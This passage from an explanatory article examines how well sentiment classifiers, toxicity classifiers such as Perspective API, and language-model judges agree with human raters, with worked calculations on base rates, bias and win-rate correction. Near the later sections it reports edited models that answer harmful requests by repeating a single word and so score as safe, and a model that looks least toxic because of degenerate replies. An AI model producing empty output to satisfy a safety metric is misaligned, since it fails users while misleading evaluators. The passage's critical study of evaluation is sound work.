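The order is nearly the same in both columns, but the gain from top to bottom is 54 points in the human ratings and only 27 in the classifier scores. Most of that difference may come from the answer options. People could answer "neither", but the classifier had to label every text positive or negative, so it would score about 50% on neutral text by chance. If a share $s$ of the texts clearly has the target sentiment and the classifier splits the rest evenly, its score is $s + (1-s)/2$. Solving for $s$ gives 4% for unchanged GPT-2 and 58% for the full method, a gain of 53 points. This calculation ignores texts with the opposite sentiment, but it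 shows how two measures that mostly agree can produce very different gains.

The human percentages also depended on which methods' outputs annotators saw side by side, which is partly why the full method scored from 61% to 84% in the paper's other comparisons.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered GPT-2 with two specialists, which were themselves GPT-2 models. They had trained one further on about 4,000 positive film reviews and the other on about 4,000 negative ones. Before each token, every model gives each candidate a score, called a logit, and the method combines them:

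$$z = z_{\text{GPT-2}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}})$$

A word that the positive specialist favours more than the negative one does becomes more likely, and a negative $\alpha$ steers the other way.

One test tried to steer openings that normally lead to cheerful text towards negative continuations. A classifier labelled 64% of DExperts' continuations negative, compared with 60% for a rival method called GeDi, 21% or less for three others, and 1% for plain GPT-2. Three crowdworkers also judged each pair of continuations. They rated DExperts better at reaching the target sentiment 62% to 78% of the time against every rival except GeDi, which came close to matching it. The votes and the classifier therefore largely agreed at the system level.

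Text could also get a high classifier score while drifting off topic. When the task was to continue negative openings positively, the positive specialist alone got the highest classifier score, 43.8% against 36.4% for DExperts. But Liu and colleagues observed that the specialists tended to steer every text towards films. The classifier was trained on the same film reviews as the specialists, so it was unlikely to give such text a lower score. The researchers avoided this problem in the human evaluation by also asking annotators which continuation was more fluent and which followed better from the opening.

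### Positive tone and the right position

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) also use "sentiment" to mean the position that a text takes. They wrote down how GPT-3 should treat eight sensitive topics, such as health and terrorism, and trained it further on 80 sample answers. Three people then rated each new answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. To measure the toxicity of the same answers, they averaged the Perspective API's scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults.

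The retrained models did better on both measures. The largest model's average rating rose by about one point. The gain was 1.8 points on questions about human characteristics such as beauty, but only 0.2 on terrorism. The average toxicity score fell.

The measures are not interchangeable, even though their results match. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a change of diet and disparaged oncologists' training in nutrition. The answer is dangerous but hardly rude, so a toxicity classifier has little to detect. Conversely, the retrained model's answer about sexual consent contained a mild vulgarity while explaining why consent matters. Solaiman and Dennison needed human evaluators because only the evaluators were judging the answers against the written positions.

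### When the classifier defines the truth

Researchers often test new training methods on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of people. A well-known example comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best tuned model under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

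$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels when two outputs answer the same prompt, so the language model's probabilities can replace the reward in the usual formula for predicting a choice. Training then adjusts those probabilities directly to fit the comparisons.

In the film-review test, GPT-2 completed the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive completion in each pair. The researchers trained models on these choices and then used a sentiment classifier as the "ground-truth" reward. Across 22 training runs, the new method achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

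This is a fair test of how efficiently a method optimises a known reward, and that efficiency cannot be measured exactly when the reward is human opinion. But the test cannot show where the classifier disagrees with people. If the classifier mistakes sarcastic praise for enthusiasm, the training choices will favour sarcasm, the model will learn to write it, and the final score will count it as a success. The test also uses only film reviews, which removes the mismatch between reviews and stories that may have hurt Ziegler and colleagues' classifier.

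*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reused the test and called the classifier "a proxy for ground truth". This wording is more careful, but the test has the same limitation. Collecting human votes on a few hundred pairs at several levels of divergence would show whether people judge the outputs to be better as the score rises.

### Recent studies of emotional steering

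Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared ways of making models express emotions such as joy, anger and fear. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each output and rated the writing from 1 to 5. The table shows three results for Llama 3.1 8B. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's internal values towards an emotion.

| Method | Target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
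|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in every layer, moderate strength | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector in every layer, high strength | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The strongest vector scores highest on emotion, but its text barely makes sense. This is a milder version of the 2019 result in which nonsense scored 99.97%. The researchers guarded against this by excluding methods with an average fluency below 4. They also compared pairs of outputs themselves, and their choices broadly matched the pattern in GPT-4o's labels, with smaller margins. Independent annotators would have been more convincing, because the researchers knew what the study was testing.

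In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at eight strengths and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 outside annotators. Moderate steering made most of the emotions stronger while keeping the text comprehensible, but it had little effect on surprise.

The abstract reports "strong alignment" between human and automatic ratings, with an average correlation of 0.776. That average is for text quality, not emotion, and the individual correlations range from 0.157 to 0.985. The same model wrote the texts and produced the automatic ratings. The correlation can be high simply because heavy steering ruins some texts, and both people and the model rate those texts low.

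For emotion, Diallo and colleagues used a classifier with a reported accuracy of 66%. At the highest steering strength, it gave higher scores than people did for four of the five emotions compared. Heavy steering may produce words that raise the classifier's score without moving readers. The gap could also arise because the classifier's score is the probability that a text belongs to a category, while the annotators rated intensity. A mildly annoyed sentence can receive a very high probability of anger. Asking people which of two texts is angrier, and checking which one the classifier scores higher, would avoid having to put probability and intensity on one scale.

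## Checking toxicity scores against human judgement

Toxicity scores at least measure something similar to what people judge when asked whether a text is toxic. The scores and human judgements agree fairly well when models often write toxic text. When toxic text is rare, a classifier may still rank models correctly even though most of the outputs it flags are harmless.

### The two RealToxicityPrompts metrics

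Much of the evidence comes from a test that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from each quarter of the Perspective API's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each one from 0 to 1.

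The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. A toy set of four prompts with five continuations each shows the calculation.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.12 | 0.62 | Yes |
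| 2 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.20, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.20 | No |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.48, 0.30, 0.22, 0.09 | 0.48 | No |
| 4 | 0.70, 0.81, 0.10, 0.66, 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.20 + 0.48 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.55, and the probability of toxicity is 2/4, or 50%. Yet only 5 of the 20 continuations (25%) reach 0.5.

The gap is wider with 25 continuations. If each one independently has a chance $q$ of reaching 0.5, the probability of toxicity is

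$$1 - (1 - q)^{25}$$

which is 22% for $q$ = 1% and 53% for $q$ = 3%. GPT-2 had a probability of toxicity of 48% on non-toxic prompts, but that doesn't mean half its outputs were toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same size of GPT-2, and about 4.2% scored above 0.5.

Scoring each prompt by the most toxic of its 25 outputs makes sense for a developer who worries about a single offensive reply, but it also gives the classifier 25 chances to make a mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, 22% of prompts will count as toxic even when all their outputs are harmless.

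Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement on two small samples. They agreed with it on 88 of 100 texts from the web, but on only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, so a language model's output differed from its training data.

### Detoxified models and human raters

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on web pages and tried three ways to make its text less toxic.

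One method was to remove documents with high Perspective scores from the training data and train a new model on the rest. The strictest version removed everything above 0.05, which left 22% of the documents. Another method was to filter outputs with a separate classifier built on BERT, a small language model. The system generated up to four outputs and returned the first one that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method was PPLM, the steering method from the previous section, set to avoid toxicity. The researchers also combined the methods.

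| Version | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

To find out whether people would notice the improvement, the researchers collected 300 samples from each version they tested. They let the model write up to 100 tokens, because 20 can be too few to judge. At least three of 49 annotators rated each sample as "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure", according to whether the continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt. The researchers dropped the "not sure" ratings (about 1% of the total) and averaged the rest, counting both toxic ratings as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

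Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the unchanged model and 0.48 across all versions. They disagreed partly because the instructions did not specify whether neutral reporting on a war, a quoted insult, satire or rudeness towards Nazis should count as toxic.

Random samples from the detoxified models would have contained very few texts with high toxicity scores, so Welbl and colleagues oversampled those texts and weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. An invented example using their sampling plan shows how much the weights matter.

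| Perspective score | Share of the model's outputs | Samples rated | Toxic according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 95% | 105 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3.5% | 105 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1% | 45 | 9 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.5% | 45 | 18 |

People found 33 of the 300 samples toxic, or 11%. Weighting each band by its share of the model's outputs gives an estimate that 1.5% of all outputs are toxic. More than half of that comes from the single toxic sample in the lowest band, and without it the estimate would be 0.6%. Sampling by score band is an efficient way to measure how often high scores are wrong, but it gives only a rough idea of how much toxic text the classifier misses.

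Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together across versions of the model, in largely the same order. Perspective was therefore useful for comparing versions, but it was much less reliable for individual outputs. Among outputs it scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the researchers detoxified the model more strongly. After the strongest measures, people judged most of these outputs not toxic. The version with all three methods had only three samples above 0.75, so the evidence is the trend across versions rather than the result for that version.

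Perspective's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.49 for the unchanged model and 0.30 for the model with the strictest data filter. The BERT classifier's correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. Filtering with Perspective may have removed most of the toxic text that Perspective can detect and left the text it scores wrongly. However, that would not explain why filtering outputs with BERT lowered Perspective's correlation to 0.35 and left BERT's own at 0.62.

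### Why the flags became less reliable

A classifier's flags can become less reliable even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 texts from a model that often writes toxic text and 10,000 from one that rarely does.

| | 20% of texts toxic | 0.5% of texts toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 2,000 | 50 |
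| Toxic texts flagged | 1,800 | 45 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 160 | 199 |
| Flags that are right | 92% | 18% |
| All verdicts that are right | 96% | 98% |

If a share $b$ of the texts is toxic (the base rate), the classifier catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}$$

The number of wrong flags barely changes between the two models, because nearly all texts from both are harmless. But the number of correct flags falls sharply along with the number of toxic texts, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would miss this.

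The automatic score also understates the improvement. Real toxicity falls by a factor of 40 in this example, from 20% to 0.5%, but the share of flagged texts falls only from 19.6% to 2.4%. If the developer removed the remaining toxic texts, the classifier would still flag 2%. In practice the rate of wrong flags would change, because detoxification also alters the harmless texts.

Base rates of toxicity have fallen a long way since 2020. In Gehman and colleagues' test, GPT-3 had a 50% probability of producing at least one output flagged as toxic in 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports about 1% for the GPT models it covers, also with 25 continuations per prompt, or roughly one flagged output in 2,500. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless texts could produce that result on its own, so two models with scores this low may differ only in how often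 the classifier wrongly flags their outputs.

### Identity words

Toxicity classifiers are much more likely to misjudge some harmless texts than others. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all outputs from the unchanged model but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. With the strictest data filter, "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5, and the share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

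Some of these flags were correct. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear. But the rise from 4.1% to 30.2% fits the base-rate explanation. As insults and threats disappear from a model's text, sentences that merely mention a group make up a larger share of what the classifier flags.

A developer who keeps training against the score may then teach the model to avoid the subject. Welbl and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how well each model predicted real sentences from Wikipedia. The unchanged model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well. Models trained on filtered data did worse on both, with a larger decline for sentences about women than men, and for sentences about ethnic minorities than European Americans. The researchers doubted that lowering the automatic score further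 would make people find the text any less toxic.

### Dialect

Perspective also scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues then used tweets as prompts and compared the automatic scores of the continuations with human ratings.

| | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
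|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, probability of toxicity | 72% | 59% |
| Unchanged model, human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest data filter, probability of toxicity | 22% | 14% |
| Strictest data filter, human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The automatic scores differ clearly between the dialects for both models, but the human ratings do not. Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation. They may be right, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. The automatic score uses only the worst of 25 continuations per prompt. If all prompts carried the same risk, 22% and 14% would correspond to about 1.0% and 0.6% of single outputs being scored as toxic. The human ratings come from 100 samples per dialect and model, with standard errors of up to 0.04, so they could not have detected a gap that small.

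The tweets' own scores show a larger gap, but the researchers collected no human ratings of the tweets. Settling the question would require annotators to rate several hundred high-scoring texts in each dialect, knowing which dialect they were reading. Welbl and colleagues did not tell annotators the dialect, and some annotators may not have known that African Americans use certain offensive words among themselves without offence.

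### Comparing two texts for toxicity

Annotators can also judge which of two texts is less toxic. Liu, Sap and colleagues used this method to test DExperts, which steers a model with two specialist models, as described in the previous section. For this task, they trained one specialist on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. They chose 120 non-toxic prompts at random, and for each prompt annotators compared two DExperts continuations with two from each of four other systems. Three crowdworkers judged each of the 960 comparisons.

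In comparisons with each rival, crowdworkers more often judged DExperts less toxic. The margin over plain GPT-2 was 10 points, and they found the two equally fluent. The improvement looks much larger in the automatic scores, where the probability of toxicity fell from 52% to 12.8%.

These results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues used the worst of 25 continuations in the automatic test but showed people random ones. If all prompts carry the same risk, a 52% probability of toxicity corresponds to about 3% of single outputs. Only about seven of the 240 GPT-2 continuations that annotators compared with DExperts would then have scored 0.5 or more. Removing seven toxic texts cannot produce a margin of 10 points, so annotators must also have reacted to milder differences. Welbl and colleagues warn that comparisons can give too much weight to small changes in texts that were never toxic.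 To measure how often a model offends people, evaluators should have them rate texts individually.

Surana and colleagues repeated the automatic part of the test on a smaller GPT-2. None of the DExperts outputs reached a toxicity score of 0.5 on the standard prompts, but 1.5% did on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements that insult minorities without slurs or swearing. The researchers call this difference a "robustness gap". The real gap may be larger, because a classifier that relies on offensive words will miss many of the politely worded insults that ToxiGen's prompts tend to produce. Nobody rated these outputs by hand, so the number of missed insults is unknown.

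### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues collected both human ratings and Perspective scores of toxicity for text from three models, each with 175 billion parameters. The models continued 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with and without an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased. InstructGPT's text was less toxic than GPT-3's by both measures when the instruction was included, but there was little difference without it.

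The choice of prompts favoured agreement between Perspective and the human judgements. The researchers spread the prompts evenly over the toxicity scale, so toxic continuations would have been much more common than in everyday use, and a larger share of Perspective's flags should have been right. They note that the even spread also inflates the absolute toxicity figures.

In the same experiment, the least toxic of the three models was also the one annotators preferred least. This was an intermediate model, trained only on answers that people had written, and annotators found that its text followed on least well from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or degenerate replies. A model can get a perfect toxicity score by writing nothing, so evaluators should report preference or fluency alongside toxicity.

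### 96% agreement with four wrong flags out of seven

More recent work reports much higher agreement. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited language models' parameters to stop the models from answering harmful questions, such as how to hack a cash machine. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, label each answer as safe or unsafe. Two annotators also labelled the answers of one edited model, Qwen2-7B, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Gemini's labels matched theirs on 95% to 98% of answers in every test.

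The table shows English results for two editing methods, DINM and FT-M, on 100 prompts. The last two rows are derived from the published counts.

| | Before editing | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the classifier | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Unsafe according to people | 88 | 3 | 29 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Flags that were wrong | 0 of 84 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 31 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

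After DINM, the classifier flagged four more answers than people did and disagreed with them on four, so all four disagreements must have been wrong flags, out of seven flags in total. A program that labelled every answer safe would have agreed with people on 97% of answers, more than the classifier did. Seven flags are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern is the same as in 2021.

This task was easier than Perspective's in several ways. It is usually clearer whether an answer helps someone hack a cash machine than whether a sentence is rude. The classifier saw whole answers instead of fragments, and the annotators' discussions removed some of the noise from the human labels. The high agreement also covers all answers, most of which were plainly safe or plainly unsafe, while Welbl and colleagues' most striking result concerns only the highest-scoring outputs.

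Dong and colleagues also found that a low score can be misleading because the classifier counted repetitive answers as safe. Some edited models responded to harmful requests by repeating a single word, such as "Car", and with strong editing, three of the models produced almost nothing else. The researchers called this "pseudo-detoxification" and began to count such answers as failures. They had chosen Qwen2-7B for the human check because it had this problem least, so the agreement figures may not hold for the other models.

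### What Perspective's scores meant

Perspective opened in 2017 and eventually covered 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and another 29 used it to filter training data.

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the instructions for labelling the training data let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. A crude joke among friends could therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the definition, so the classifier learned a broader concept of toxicity than its users thought they were measuring.

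Perspective judged each text without the conversation around it. It also read only the first 501 characters, or less than 100 words of English, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention. This hardly affected the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but Perspective would have missed an insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's long answer. Scores also differed between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

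Researchers also disagreed about how to read the number. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw had scaled the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic, and hardly any real collection looks like that. If a score $s$ is the right probability for such a set, then in a collection where a share $b$ of texts is toxic the odds become

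$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

In Jigsaw's balanced set, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 20% of texts are toxic, the odds fall to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, or a probability of 43%. If 0.5% are toxic, the probability is 1.5%. This assumes that the toxic and harmless texts resemble those in Jigsaw's set, which a language model's output may not. Still, a score of 0.75 could be correct on Jigsaw's set and badly misleading for a detoxified model.

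Hartmann and colleagues' most serious complaint is circularity. Developers removed text that Perspective scored as toxic from the training data, then used Perspective to grade the resulting model. If Perspective wrongly scores sentences about gay people as toxic, the filter removes them, the model writes fewer of them, and the model's score improves. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this by filtering outputs with BERT instead. Human ratings are a better safeguard because the raters did not choose the training data.

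### Rescoring the same texts

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling its users. Updates were reasonable, since slurs and coded insults change, but users could not choose to stay with an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023 to measure the effect. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The researchers report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the counts in their table fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%.

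They also rescored the outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark that Stanford University runs. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of all outputs that Perspective flags. Scores changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

That jump came from a drop in the model's score from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models scored between 8% and 11%, so a small change could move one past a dozen others. The least toxic models hardly moved. The more serious problem is that newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so a new model would look better than an old one even if both wrote equally toxic text. A paper only a few months old reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for one detoxification method, but rescoring the same outputs gave 23.6%.

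The labels on the prompts cause a subtler error. Researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and most have kept the labels from 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well as the outputs, the models' toxicity figures rose, especially for toxic prompts. The prompts still labelled toxic were presumably the most toxic ones, which led to more toxic continuations.

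The newer scores may be closer to people's judgements, but Pozzobon and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings, so their results do not show which version was more accurate.

### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. The company stopped taking requests for access after February and will not directly help users move to another tool.

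Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. The table shows which comparisons will still be possible.

| Comparison | Possible after the closure? |
|---|---|
| Two old models that the same version of Perspective scored | Yes, from the published scores |
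| A new model with an old model's published score | No |
| A new model with an old model whose outputs still exist | Yes, if one classifier scores both sets of outputs |
| Another classifier with Perspective | Yes, on the archived texts |

Anyone who still has access to the classifier could score the outputs they expect to need and record the date. Saving the outputs matters more, because a later classifier can rescore them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the classifier has changed, and all the older models need new scores.

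Detoxify is the most widely used open replacement for Perspective. Evaluators can download it and keep a fixed version, which avoids silent updates. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages. The developers warn in its documentation that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's intention.

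Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that anyone can download. The evaluator writes a policy defining what counts as a violation, and the model checks each text against it. This makes the definition explicit, but teams with different policies measure different things, so they should publish the exact wording. Surana and colleagues cite research in which these two models failed to flag hateful statements phrased as metaphors. OpenAI's moderation service is free but closed, and the model behind its default name can change, as Perspective's did.

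People should check any toxicity classifier by reading some of the outputs it flags and some of those it passes. If they find 40 of 100 flagged outputs toxic, between about 30% and 50% of all the flags are right. Checking the passed outputs takes more work. If people find nothing toxic in 300 random ones, the classifier could be missing toxic text in up to 1% of the outputs it passes. For a modern chatbot, that may be more outputs than the classifier flags.

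In Welbl and colleagues' survey, 62% of annotators said at least once that reading toxic text affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language did. The researchers limited texts with high toxicity scores to 30% of each set and let annotators switch to other work or leave the project.

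## Using a language model in place of annotators

A language model can follow written instructions, so an evaluator can ask it the same question as the annotators. Unlike a sentiment or toxicity classifier, this model judge can read the prompt and compare two outputs directly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues popularised the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But even a judge with high agreement can get the win rate wrong if its mistakes favour one model.

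### Setting up a judge

To compare two outputs, the judge receives the user's prompt, the outputs labelled A and B, the criteria and the permitted answers. A common format has five grades, from a clear win for A to a clear win for B, with a tie in the middle. The evaluator leaves out the models' names and runs each pair twice, swapping the outputs the second time. The protocol should include the judge's full prompt and exact version, and the rule for combining the two verdicts.

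For toxicity, the prompt gives the judge a single text, a definition and a list of answers. The wording should match what the human raters saw, or the two sets of labels will measure different things. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a prompt that defines five levels from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and a longer one that adds three example comments rated low, medium and high.

### Validating it on human verdicts

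Before trusting the judge, an evaluator needs human verdicts on a random sample of the pairs the judge will score. Suppose people prefer A on 140 of 200 sampled pairs and B on 60. The judge picks A on 112 of the 140 and B on 48 of the 60, so it agrees with people 80% of the time in both cases. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 60 pairs, and its 95% interval runs from about 70% to 90%.

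The evaluator should compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, as GDPval does for its automated grader. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt to raise the judge's agreement with people on the sample should use new pairs for the final check.

The sample should come from the models under comparison, because a judge that can tell a strong model from a weak one may not be able to separate two of similar quality. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the models were similar. It also found that the judges that most often picked the better output didn't always rank the models most accurately.

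### True and observed win rates

Let $w$ be the share of pairs on which people prefer model A. The judge is right with probability $a$ when people prefer A and with probability $b$ when they prefer B. It picks A either correctly, on a share $wa$ of all pairs, or by mistake, on a share $(1-w)(1-b)$. The observed win rate is therefore

$$k = wa + (1-w)(1-b)$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.8, a true win rate of 70% appears as 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%. Solving for $w$ recovers the true rate:

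$$w = \frac{k + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Here that is 0.42 / 0.6, or 70%.

When $a$ and $b$ are equal and above 0.5, the judge's mistakes pull every result towards 50% but leave the same model ahead. When $a$ and $b$ differ, the mistakes can put the wrong model ahead.

| True win rate of A | Observed, $a$ = 0.8, $b$ = 0.8 | Observed, $a$ = 0.9, $b$ = 0.7 | Observed, $a$ = 0.80, $b$ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
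| 30% | 38% | 48% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 62% | 72% | 73% |

In an even contest, the judges in the second and third columns are both right on 80% of pairs, but A wins 60–40 with the judge in the third column. The last column uses accuracies that Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* for Gemini 1.0 Pro with one of their prompts. If those accuracies applied to every match-up, A's observed win rate would be at least 57%, even if people preferred B every time.

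The researchers attribute the gap between $a$ and $b$ to differences between the models. They had already run each pair in both orders, so the gap was not simply due to a habit of picking the first output. When one model is much better, a judge easily recognises its usual wins but tends to miss the weaker model's occasional ones. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracies (0.70 and 0.65) were much more even than Gemini's (0.78 and 0.53).

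### Correcting the win rate

Gao and colleagues tested two ways of estimating the true rate. Bayesian Win Rate Sampling uses human verdicts on some pairs to work out which values of $a$, $b$ and $k$ are plausible given the counts. It draws 10,000 sets of these values, puts each into the inverted formula, and takes the mean of the results or the peak of their distribution.

The other method builds on a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. It treats the true winner of each pair as unknown, and estimates the win rate and each judge's accuracy together from the pattern of agreement among several judges. It needs no human verdicts, but it assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful here, because the six judges were two language models with three prompts each. If all of them favour longer text, the method will count their agreement as accuracy.

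The table shows the average error in the win rate, in percentage points, on two collections of stories and one of summaries. Any human verdicts used in the correction were on outputs from a different pair of models.

| Method | HANNA (stories) | OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | SummEval (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.9 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| Dawid-Skene, no human verdicts | 13.2 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
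| Dawid-Skene, with human verdicts | 8.1 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| Win Rate Sampling, with human verdicts | 9.5 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The corrections helped on summaries but sometimes made the estimates for stories worse. Dawid-Skene without human verdicts reduced the error slightly on two of three collections of chatbot answers and increased it on the third. Both methods were generally more accurate than the uncorrected rate once people had judged about 30% of the pairs under comparison. But an evaluator with that many human verdicts could also report the win rate from those verdicts alone, which is a harder baseline to beat than the uncorrected rate.

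The inverted formula can also give impossible answers. If $a$ and $b$ are 0.8 and the judge picks A on 85% of pairs, the corrected win rate is 108%. Either the accuracies are wrong for these models or the observed rate is too high by chance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the inverted formula with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't estimate $a$ and $b$. It starts from the human win rate on the sample and adjusts it for how much the judge's win rate differs between the sample and the other pairs:

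$$\hat{w} = w_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(k_{\text{rest}} - k_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose people prefer A on 70% of the sample, and the judge picks A on 60% of the sample and 62% of the rest. The basic method sets $\lambda$ to 1 and gives 72%. A tuned version chooses $\lambda$ to make the interval as narrow as possible, so a poor judge has less influence.

As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues, the interval should cover sampling error in both the human verdicts and the judge's. The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to 200 pairs with human verdicts and 1,000 more with only the judge's, assuming that the true win rate is 70% and that the judge is right 80% of the time whichever output is better.

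| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 human verdicts alone | ±6.4 points |
| Inverted formula | ±10.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±5.4 points |

The inverted formula estimates the win rate less precisely than the human verdicts alone. Even with the best method, the 1,000 automatic verdicts add only as much precision as about 73 more human ones. With unlimited automatic verdicts, the 200 human verdicts would give the precision of about 295. A judge with 80% accuracy therefore can't save much human work when the aim is a precise win rate, although a more accurate judge would save more.

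The inverted formula can mislead if evaluators save work by reusing values of $a$ and $b$ measured on a different model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with judges that marked two small models' exam answers right or wrong. On biology questions, $a + b - 1$ for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's (0 means the verdicts carry no information). On these questions, a correction that applied one model's error rates to both put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model before applying the same correction to more than one.

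### Position, length and the judge's own outputs

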